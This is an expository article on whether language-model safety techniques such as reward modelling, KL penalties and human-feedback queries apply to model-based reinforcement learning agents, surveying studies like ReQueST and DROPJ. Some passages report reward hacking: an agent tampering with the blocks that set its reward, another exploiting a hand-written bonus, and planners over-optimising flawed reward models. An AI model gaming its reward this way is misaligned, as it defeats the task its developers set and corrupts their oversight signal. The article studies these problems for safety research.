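# Applying language-model safety techniques to model-based reinforcement learning agents

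## How does a model-based reinforcement learning agent differ from a fine-tuned language model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system also has a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and it uses those predictions either to choose its next action or to practise without acting. Developers may supply the model, as they can with the rules of chess, or the system may learn it from experience. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead starts by learning to predict human-written text. Its developers then train it further, which is called fine-tuning, until it answers questions and carries out tasks as they intend.

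Researchers developed or refined most current safety techniques on language models, and many of these techniques rely on features of those models. For example, a language model's behaviour starts out close to human behaviour, and the model often writes out its reasoning in words before it acts. A model-based agent may have neither feature, so whether a technique carries over depends a good deal on how the two kinds of system work.

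### States, actions and rewards

For example, a small wheeled robot might have to cross a room to a charging dock, with a table in between. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment, meaning its position, its heading and the table's location. Its *actions* are the things it can do next, such as rolling forward or turning left. Each action leads to a new state and a *reward*, which here is 1 when the robot reaches the dock and 0 at every other step.

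Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formal version. A transition function $T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ maps situations to actions. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

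$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rolling straight to the dock has a return of $0.9^9$, about 0.39, from ten steps away and a return of 1 from one step away. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the return from each state. In the example, it rises steadily as the robot gets nearer, even though the reward stays at 0 until the last step.

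A model-free agent learns without an estimate of $T$, by trying actions and repeating the ones that lead to reward. A model-based agent has an approximation of $T$, which it can use to predict the consequences of an action before taking it.

The main alternative to learning from reward is imitation. A person steers a robot across a room a few hundred times, and the robot learns to copy the steering. Yu and colleagues point out that the quantity and quality of the demonstrations limit imitation, while an agent that learns from reward can surpass the people who trained it. But it can also learn harmful behaviour that the reward doesn't penalise. If the quickest route runs under a table and snaps off the robot's antenna, and the reward doesn't account for the antenna, reinforcement learning will favour that route.

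### How developers train a language model

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It learns to continue a text roughly as the people who write such texts would, and is not rewarded for achieving anything. Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model again learns by imitation, this time from a smaller and better-chosen set of example answers.

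The terms from the robot example also apply to text generation. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) treats the prompt plus the text generated so far as the state, each token as an action, and a complete response as an episode. The next state is the existing text with one more token added, so the effect of each action within a single response is certain, whereas the robot may skid when it tries to move.

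Next comes the *reward model*. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a network to give each response a score that accounts for those choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the gap between their scores. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) has it in this form:

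$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average of $\log \sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$ over the collected pairs, where $y^+$ is the response that people preferred. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score has no meaning on its own.

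Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers rarely let it chase the score freely. They keep a copy of the model from before this stage, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the new policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

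The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

This objective has an exact solution, and the solution shows what the penalty does:

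$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

The best policy reweights the original model's probabilities according to score. With $\beta = 1$, a response that scores 2 points higher than another has its probability multiplied by about 7.4 relative to the other's. A response that had zero probability under the original model stays at zero, whatever its score. OpenAI applied a penalty of this kind to each token when it turned GPT-3 into the instruction-following model InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the purpose as limiting *over-optimisation* of the reward model, which means raising the score until true quality levels off or falls. The right penalty weight $\beta$ depends on how far the developers trust the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the usual $\beta$ was 0.05, but the experimenters lowered it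 to 0.0325 for their largest reward models, which they expected to be harder to over-optimise. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular shortcut that aims at the same objective but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

A newer stage of training needs no human judgement, because a program can check the answer. The model attempts mathematics problems with known solutions, or writes code that must pass tests, and its reward depends on whether it succeeds. Yu and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as products of large-scale reinforcement learning. Such models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. Training reinforces whatever reasoning ends in a correct result, whether or not a person would have reasoned that way.

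Developers normally freeze a language model's weights when fine-tuning ends. To answer a question, the model samples one token after another from its policy. It usually doesn't search through possible answers for the one that the reward model would score highest.

### How a model-based agent works

Suppose the robot has driven around the room for an hour and logged what its camera recorded, what it did, what reward followed and what the camera recorded next. It can learn a *world model* from this log. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the general design. An encoder compresses the history of observations and actions, $h_t$, into an internal vector, the *latent state* $z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$. For any action, a predictor gives a distribution over the next latent state and the reward, $p_\theta(z_{t+1}, r_t \mid z_t, a_t)$. Some versions also predict images, safety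 costs or the end of the episode. The agent can feed each predicted state back into the predictor to produce an *imagined rollout*, a sequence of future states that the world model predicts for a given sequence of actions.

The latent state is a list of unlabelled numbers. The table's position may be spread over dozens of them, or the encoder may have dropped it. Wang and colleagues consider this the main interpretive weakness of such models. Some world models include a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures, while others have no decoder and keep only what helps to predict rewards and values.

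An agent can use its world model in two main ways.

**Planning at decision time.** A *planner* compares candidate action sequences inside the world model and picks one. For robots and other continuous control problems, the common method is *model predictive control*. It runs as a loop:

1. Encode the latest observation into a latent state.
2. Generate many candidate action sequences, each a few steps long.
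3. Roll each one forward in the world model and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Improve the best candidates and repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.
5. Execute the first action or first few actions of the winner, observe what really happened, and start again.

Frequent replanning stops prediction errors from accumulating, because every real observation corrects the starting point of the next plan. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this replanning loop in TD-MPC2, a widely used agent that plans entirely in latent space.

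Short plans raise a difficulty. If the robot looks three steps ahead and the dock is ten steps away, every candidate plan has a predicted reward of zero, and the planner has nothing to choose by. The value function fills the gap. The planner scores a plan of length $H$ by its predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the state where it ends:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r_{t+k} + \gamma^H\, V(\hat z_{t+H})$$

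Three steps towards the dock leave the robot seven steps away, where the value is $0.9^6$, about 0.53. Discounting that value by $0.9^3$ gives the plan a score of 0.39. Three steps in the opposite direction leave the robot thirteen steps away, and that plan scores 0.21. The planner picks the first plan, although the robot receives no reward during either one.

In an agent with a short horizon, the planner mostly pursues the value function's estimate, and mistakes in that estimate matter as much as mistakes about physics. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) describes an example in Newt, a descendant of TD-MPC2. At the start of reinforcement learning, planning with the world model did worse than following a policy trained to copy demonstrations, which the paper attributes to an inaccurate value function.

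When the choices are separate moves, as in board games, the planner can search a tree. It explores promising moves and the moves that could follow them, then applies the value function to the states at the ends of the branches. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, searched using the real rules of the game, while its successor, MuZero, learned a substitute for them. Wang and colleagues note that MuZero's model supports this search by predicting rewards, values and good moves, without ever reconstructing an observation, and that its latent state need not resemble a board. Training then adjusts the policy and the value function to match the search results more closely, so the next search starts from better guesses.

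**Training a policy on imagined rollouts.** The agents in the Dreamer line, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2020, mostly practise in their own predictions. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the three parts of a Dreamer agent: a world model, a critic (the value function) and an actor (the policy). The actor acts inside the world model for a number of steps, the critic estimates what would follow, and training makes actions with good imagined results more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the target for each imagined step:

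$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda\, V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right)$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how soon the calculation switches from predicted rewards to the critic's estimate. At $\lambda = 0$, it uses one predicted reward and then the critic's estimate. At $\lambda = 1$, it adds up the predicted rewards to the end of the rollout and uses the critic's estimate only at that point. The textbook's sample code sets $\lambda$ to 0.95.

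Once trained, such a policy chooses actions directly, without search. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as moving the computation for planning into training. The finished agent may not use the world model to make decisions, though Wang and colleagues warn that the policy can keep biases it picked up from imagined experience.

Hafner explained on the podcast TalkRL that earlier Dreamer agents alternated between training the policy inside the world model and using it to collect new data, which corrected errors in the model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) instead trained Dreamer 4 on recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, without letting it interact with the game during training. The training had three phases. First, the network learned to predict video from past frames and actions. Next, it learned to imitate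 the players' actions and to predict rewards for a set of tasks. Last, reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts improved the policy, with a penalty for straying from the imitated one.

### Five points of comparison

| | Fine-tuned language model | Model-based reinforcement learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where competence comes from | Predicting human text, then fine-tuning | Predicting what actions do, then search or practice against a reward |
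| What the reward does | Adjusts a system that can already do a great deal | Determines which plans or habits the agent settles on, often from the start |
| Whether optimisation continues after training | Mostly no: the model samples from a fixed policy, sometimes after long reasoning | Yes, at every step, if the agent plans; no, if it only runs a policy trained in imagination |
| What a person can read | The answer, and often reasoning in words | The actions, and in some designs pictures of predicted futures; not the latent state |
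| Whether learning continues in use | Usually no | Often yes, since new experience repairs the world model; no for agents trained only on recordings |

Most of these rows describe tendencies, and the differences in the first two have blurred the most. Language models now get a great deal of reinforcement learning, some of it on tasks where imitating people is not the goal. World-model agents increasingly start by learning from human data, as Dreamer 4 did with 2,541 hours of human play. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview that has since been updated, likens the Dreamer 4 recipe to that of language models: pretrain a large transformer on varied data, then train a policy on synthetic rollouts. It adds that in a language model the policy and the world model are the same network. Robotics also has a hybrid, which NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* calls a "world-action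 model". This is a robot policy that begins as a pretrained video or world model and then learns to produce actions.

Some systems are hard to classify as one or the other. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) presents language models trained on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict how digital environments respond to an agent, using reasoning in text. These are world models in the full sense, and a person can read their predictions. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a robot policy is trained inside a video world model while GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, classifies each imagined attempt as a success or failure, so the reward comes from a network trained mostly on human text and images.

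Model-based agents differ from one another on the third row. MuZero and Newt search every time they act. Dreamer does not, and in that respect a trained Dreamer policy is closer to a language model than to MuZero. A language model that reasons for an hour, or drafts twenty answers and keeps one, is also doing a kind of search. But producing text that weighs options is different from running a numerical procedure solely to find the action sequence with the highest predicted score. The numerical procedure will favor action sequences whose scores are most inflated by errors.

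Developers choose for each product whether it keeps learning after deployment. In April 2026, the robotics company AgiBot described a system in which a fleet of deployed robots keeps improving a shared policy by reinforcement learning. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* explores further training of Dreamer-type agents at test time. Language models could in principle keep learning in the same way, and the maker of a model-based agent can switch learning off.

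The fourth row looks most like a difference in kind. A planner that compares latent rollouts leaves no written account of why it chose one. A decoder can show what the agent expects to see, but not why that future scored well. The first row may matter more for safety, though, if some researchers are right that much of the good behaviour of today's language models comes from pretraining on human text.

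### What the strongest world-model agents can do

Dreamer 4's main test was to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, starting with nothing in a random world. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues report that over 1,000 one-hour episodes, the agent reached the stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, the iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds by learning from recordings alone. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, reached the iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Practice in imagination helped most on the hardest steps. Dreamer's previous version, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds in 0.4% of episodes after 100 million steps of play in the real game, though the two set-ups differ too much to compare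 directly.

The world model is good enough for people to play in. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulated Minecraft, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best rival model. Dreamer 4's world model also kept most of its accuracy at predicting what an action would do when only 100 of the 2,541 hours had keyboard and mouse records. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds.

The diamond result can suggest more long-range planning than the agent actually does. Dreamer 4 uses a discount factor of 0.997 per step, and the game runs at 20 steps a second, so a reward one minute away counts for about 3% of its full size, and one 20 minutes away for practically nothing. To cover the longer time span, the researchers defined 20 tasks, each with its own reward, and the agent learned to carry them out. During the test, the researchers prompted it with one task after another in a fixed order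 that they had chosen.

Newt covers a broader range of tasks than Dreamer 4, but in less depth. Hansen and colleagues trained this single agent on 200 control tasks at once, from simulated walking robots to arcade games, with a written instruction and 10 to 40 demonstrations for each. It learned faster and scored higher overall than the other reinforcement learning methods they tried. On 20 new tasks, a short period of further training brought its average score to 0.868, against 0.480 for an agent trained from scratch. In most of eight test tasks, Newt did nearly as well when it carried out a plan of up to 48 steps without feedback, although it had trained on predictions only 3 steps long. In the cases where this failed, its predictions of a walking body drifted, a simulated lander did not brake at its target, and an Atari game had random events that no model could foresee. On Atari and two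 other groups of tasks, Newt often did no better than plain imitation.

The common method for physical robots in 2026 is to take a policy that already imitates human demonstrations and improve it by reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator. *WoVR+* (2026) recorded 120 attempts at each of six manipulation tasks, then trained without using the robots again. Success rose from 39.2% to 55.8% (from 47 to 67 successes, with 20 trials per task). In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), average success over four tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. *WorldSample* (2026) combines a world model with learning on the robot itself and reports 82% success, compared with 56% for the same kind of learning without a world model. Gains can also be small and uneven. *Physical Canvas* (2026), whose simulator predicts touch as well as vision, reports a rise from 59.1% to 70.8% for a strong starting policy, but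 a weak one rose only from 11.2% to 19.1% and never solved two of the four tasks.

These figures come from different robots and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that practice in a learned model transfers to real hardware. This practice does not yet work as well as practice in a good hand-built simulator. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compared the two on simulated robot tasks. Policies trained in learned world models beat imitation in every configuration but trailed policies trained in the original simulator.

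Language models have begun to compete with reinforcement learning agents on the same tasks. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of standard test environments and asked it to write control programs. The programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far less experience of the environment, and people can read them line by line. But the method needs an environment whose rules exist as code, which isn't true of physical environments. Agents with learned world models therefore remain the natural choice for physical tasks, and we still need to work out how to make them safe.

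The techniques at issue are these:

- Reward modelling: training a network on human judgements and using its score as the reward.
- Limits on optimisation: stopping or weakening the pursuit of a score before its flaws dominate the result.
- The KL penalty: charging a policy for moving away from a trusted original.
- Uncertainty penalties, which come from model-based reinforcement learning itself: marking down plans whose outcome the world model cannot predict reliably.
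- Output monitoring: running a separate check that flags or blocks unsafe outputs.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring: checking the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts.
- Behavioural testing: putting a system through difficult or deceptive situations before release.
- Written principles: training a system to follow rules stated in ordinary language.

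## Can a reward model trained on human judgements steer a planner?

A reward model trained on human judgements can steer a planner, at least on the fairly simple tasks that researchers have tried. Planners guided by such a model have crossed mazes, driven a simulated car and collected apples in a 3D arena. In several of these experiments, the agent learned to avoid a hazard without first running into it.

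### A technique that began with agents

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, asked which they preferred, and trained a reward model on the answers. The agents were model-free, and one of them, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do a backflip. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a general research direction for aligning agents with what people want. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) lists the training of InstructGPT, a language model, among the later work that uses the 2017 method. Steering a planner with a reward model applies the method to agents again, this time model-based ones.

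The Bradley-Terry formula used to compare chatbot responses also predicts which of two clips a person will choose. The only change is that the score of a clip $\tau$ is the sum of the rewards of its steps, $\sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$. A planner needs a reward for every step, but people judge only the whole clip, so training has to work out how much each step contributed to their judgement.

However, it is doubtful that people judge clips by summing their rewards. Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. If the scrape has a reward of −1 and nothing else in either clip has any reward, the sums are 0 and −1. The formula then gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred, although most people would choose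 the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to *regret*, which measures how far a clip's decisions fall short of the best available ones. When the effects of actions are certain, it is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best possible policy. If the crash will cost 50, the first clip has a regret of 50. The second has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best result that the car could still achieve. In their experiments, this formula predicted real people's choices better than the sum did, and it led to policies that suited people better.

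This problem mostly doesn't affect language models. Two complete responses to the same prompt start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and Knox and colleagues note that the two formulas agree in that case. The formulas can disagree on clips cut from the middle of an agent's behaviour, which usually start in different states and stop before the consequences of the agent's actions appear.

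### Judging things that never happened

An agent without a world model can only show people what it has already done, so a person can label a drive off a cliff only after it has happened. An agent with a world model can simulate the drive first, and a decoder can turn the predicted states into video for a person to judge. This requires a decoder or some other way to display the predictions, so it doesn't work directly with designs like MuZero's, which never reconstruct observations.

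Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned this idea into a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It has three steps:

1. Collect experience without any rewards, for example by acting at random, and use it to train a world model and a model of likely starting states.
2. Generate imagined clips, ask a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and train a reward model on the labels. Repeat until the person is satisfied with what the reward model scores highly and what it scores poorly.
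3. Plan with the world model and the reward model, using model predictive control.

The reward model has several networks (four in the experiments) that each estimate the probabilities of the three labels. Each label has a fixed reward, such as 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. If the networks' average estimate for a step is 20% good, 10% unsafe and 70% neutral, the step's reward is 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.8.

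Random clips would waste much of the person's time, so ReQueST searches for clips that are worth asking about. It starts from an imagined clip and adjusts its states and actions step by step to maximise

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

$J$ measures how useful a label for the clip would be, and $p(\tau)$ is the probability the world model assigns to the clip. A high $\lambda$ keeps the clips realistic, while a low $\lambda$ allows less realistic clips that may be more informative.

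ReQueST uses four versions of $J$, and a small navigation task illustrates them. An agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. It starts in a corner near the goal during training, but in the opposite corner during the test, with the trap between it and the goal.

- Maximising disagreement among the networks produced clips around the edges of the goal and the trap, where the right label was least certain.
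- Maximising the predicted reward exposes places where the reward model is too generous. Early in training, these clips ended in the far corner, because the reward model had extrapolated that moving further up and to the right, past the goal, was good. The user labelled them neutral and so removed an error that a planner would have exploited.
- Minimising the predicted reward produced clips inside the trap, which confirmed where the danger lay.
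- Maximising the distance from all earlier clips pushed the queries into the corners of the square, which helped to establish that the goal and the trap did not extend that far.

The finished reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared this agent with others whose real behaviour the user had labelled during training. Those agents had rarely gone near the trap, so the user had not labelled it, and they failed 75% of the time.

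This task suited the method unusually well. Reddy and colleagues wrote its physics by hand, let each query jump to any point in the square, and used a program in place of a human user. When the agent started from the same corner in the test as in training, ReQueST did no better than its rivals and sometimes worse. Their result on Car Racing, a video game that the agent sees as images, is stronger evidence, because ReQueST had to learn its world model and still beat the same rivals. In that game, leaving out the clips with the lowest predicted reward hurt performance most, since the user seldom sees much dangerous driving unless the method searches for it.

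### Human contractors and a 3D arena

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ReQueST would work with real people and a more complicated world. The agent sees a simulated arena in first person. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it. The first version of the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

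Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 person-hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall. Their 15,000 recordings, about 10 million frames, trained the world model. The reward model needed only 10 person-hours of *reward sketches*. To make a sketch, a contractor watches a 50-frame imagined clip and draws a curve showing how well the agent is doing at each moment. The curve rises as the agent approaches an apple and drops to the bottom when the agent gets too close to the edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The researchers then searched for 200 more, half with a very high predicted reward and half with a very low one.

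The planner generated 128 random rollouts of 100 steps each, picked the one with the highest predicted return, carried out its first 50 actions, and then planned again. A 15-second episode took about 15 minutes to compute on 50 machines.

The agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. A model-free agent that received the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Rahtz and colleagues counted 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training with ReQueST. Contractors caused all of these falls by mistake while recording, because the agent did not act in the arena until its training was over.

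In the second version of the arena, the hazard is reward tampering, or interfering with the mechanism that delivers the reward. The arena contains two red blocks, and the distance between them sets a conventional agent's reward. The environment moves one block to signal each reward, but an agent that moves the other can corrupt the signal for the rest of the episode. The model-free agent learned to push the blocks apart and hardly did the task. The planner's reward came from a network trained on sketches, so moving the blocks did not increase its reward, and the contractors had also marked closeness to a block as bad. The planner was the only agent that could do the task, although it touched blocks more often than it had fallen off edges, especially where space was tight.

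This result on tampering is encouraging, but it depended on contractors being able to see that the agent was about to touch a block. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways people can't recognise, and people would then need help to judge the clips.

The sketches also reintroduced the confusion between the reward for a moment and the value of a position. Because the curve rises as the agent nears an apple, the plan with the highest total reward is to walk up to an apple and stay there. The researchers therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward suddenly dropped from a high value, as it does when an eaten apple disappears. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by walking up to an apple, then repeatedly turning sharply away and looking back.

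### Comparisons, with and without reasons

Choosing the better of two clips is easier than drawing a consistent curve. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) used a method called MoP-RL to collect comparisons of imagined clips taken from the planner itself. The candidate plans are close to random in the planner's first round of search, and in later rounds they converge on whatever the reward model scores highest. MoP-RL keeps some candidates from every round and asks the user to compare the pairs that should be most informative. The late candidates tend to show any flaw in the reward model, so the user can correct it.

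In a simple maze, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE, a model-free method, needed 200. Both used 60 comparisons. But training MoP-RL's world model had taken another 1,000 runs, and PEBBLE's preparation had taken only 150. On a task that easy, the world model reduces the total number of runs only if it is reused for many users or goals, as Liu and colleagues suggest it could be. MoP-RL's advantage was clearer in a maze that the agent saw as images. MoP-RL succeeded in 25% of attempts, or 68.8% with ten demonstrations, and PEBBLE never succeeded. A program that made no mistakes provided all the comparisons in both mazes.

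Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used real people and also asked for their reasons. Their method, DROPJ, first trains a world model on 600 recorded games of Car Racing, mostly careful driving with some deliberate mistakes. A person then drives inside the learned simulator with the arrow keys for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each. This replaces ReQueST's search for informative clips, which took more than three minutes of computing per clip in their tests. A person who understands the game can choose to drive onto the grass or take a difficult corner, and the resulting clips were more varied than ReQueST's.

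DROPJ cuts these drives into pairs of 20-step clips. The person says whether each clip is safe, and chooses the better one only if both are. The answers become labels for the first clip:

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are unsafe, or both are safe and equally good | 0.5 |
| Both are safe and the second is better | 0.25 |
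| Only the second clip is safe | 0 |

The label is the probability that the reward model should assign to a preference for the first clip. A label of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two clips' total rewards, and training on that comparison stops widening the gap once it reaches that size. With a label of 1, training keeps widening the gap, however large it gets. The reward model therefore tends to treat leaving the road as worse than any ordinary difference in driving. Kazantzidis and colleagues state a theorem that reward models trained this way put safety first, but they show only that the safety labels have a stronger effect during training. This is a good reason to expect safer driving, but it doesn't guarantee it.

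The 500 comparisons with reasons took about 66 minutes, or just under 8 seconds each. Plain comparisons took 59 to 62 minutes, so giving reasons added little time. Over ten test drives, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than the cars trained without them. It slowed down for bends that the others often took too fast. This lowered its return, but the difference was statistically significant only against the car trained on plain comparisons that allowed ties. When a second person labelled the clips, the car never touched the grass and had an average return of 2,086. A model-free agent trained on the game's true score reached about 2,800, but spent some 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

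The label weights also let developers choose which hazard the agent tries hardest to avoid. In a harder version of the game that included potholes, lowering the pothole weight from 1 to 0.95 made the agent hit more potholes but almost never leave the road. Lowering the grass weight instead had the opposite effect. The control is less precise when one accident leads to another. When Kazantzidis and colleagues added other cars and gave collisions a lower weight, the agent also hit more potholes, because the other cars knocked it into them.

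The planners that used real people's judgements did not search very thoroughly. DROPJ's planner compared 15 action sequences at a time, some of them fixed in advance, and the apple-eating agent's planner compared 128 random ones. A more thorough search would be more likely to find plans that the reward model overrates, a problem known as over-optimisation.

### What the method depends on

People have to be able to make out what a clip shows. In the 3D arena, imagined apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that most of their reward model's mistakes arose because contractors could not judge distances well in blurry video. In DROPJ, two people independently reviewed the same 600 pairs, and both skipped 172 of them because of visual glitches, ambiguity or other problems. Searching for informative clips can make this problem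 worse. In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues got the best results when they allowed only clips that followed the world model's predictions exactly, because stranger clips were hard to interpret.

Better world models should ease this problem. People can already play most of a set of test tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulated Minecraft, and clips of that quality would be much easier to judge than the ones from 2022. Better models could also let developers watch an agent's likely behaviour before releasing it. Rahtz and colleagues wanted to do this, but their world model didn't stay coherent for a whole episode.

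The recordings also have to show the hazards, or at least situations close to them. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an accident, then retrained both models with new sketches. The agent was about as safe as before. Near misses were enough because contractors had marked the area around each hazard as bad. But some hazards have no near misses. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go. Developers could record the robot dropping plastic cups and hope that the world model generalises. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including controlled accidents of this kind. Few people have the skill to make recordings for a task like flying a helicopter.

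The training data also needs to include good outcomes. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the sketches with ReQueST's original three labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples from which to learn the task.

A reward model can also fail when conditions change after training. The DROPJ car could drive the track in the opposite direction and cope with a wider road, and it still did well when either the road or the grass changed colour. When both changed, its performance fell sharply, most likely because the reward model had learned to look for grey and avoid green, a rule that was enough to explain every comparison in the training data.

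The agent can cause such a shift itself, since a planner visits states that its training clips did not contain. Rahtz and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out sketches poorly predicted the agent's performance, and they give this shift as one reason. They ended up choosing their reward model's settings by testing agents in the arena, which would defeat the purpose in a setting where accidents matter. One remedy is to keep collecting data as the agent changes. *World-VLA-Loop*, a robot-training system described in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the world model for this reason.

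Finally, the labels have to be reliable, especially those about safety. Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted their labels to test how much error DROPJ could tolerate. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the return fell only a little and the car stayed on the road. When they corrupted answers about safety, DROPJ was somewhat robust with up to 10% of them wrong, but its performance collapsed once the share passed about 15%.

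Careful people stayed well within that limit. Excluding pairs that either skipped, the two labellers disagreed on 2% of the safety-critical pairs and 23% of the others. It is easy to see whether a car is on the grass, but Reddy and colleagues doubt that people could meaningfully judge an agent that manages a public transport system or a long course of drug treatment, where decisions may take a long time to show their effects.

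### Vision-language models as judges

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers now use vision-language models instead, which are trained on both images and text. Yu and colleagues describe several ways to use them. A model can measure how well a picture of the current state matches a written description of the task, or it can supply preferences about the agent's behaviour in place of a person. Some researchers use a general model as it is, and others train it further on examples from the task.

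In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of 22 of these judges by giving them a written instruction and a video of a robot's attempt, and asking for a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). The test had 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot, each with a reference score checked by a person. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. Accuracy also varied widely between sets of videos. Gemini 3 Pro's average error was 0.40 on one set and 1.49 on another.

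Lee and colleagues then trained their own judges. Most robot recordings show successes, which teach a judge little about failure, so the researchers created artificial failures by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video off before the robot finished. Their larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error of all 22, at 0.67, although it is probably much smaller than the leading general models. Without the artificial failures, the smaller version's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

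The more important test was whether a robot could learn from these scores. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using rewards from a person or from one of two models, and ran 20 trials of each result:

| Source of the reward | Moves a toy monkey onto a towel | Opens a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
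| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

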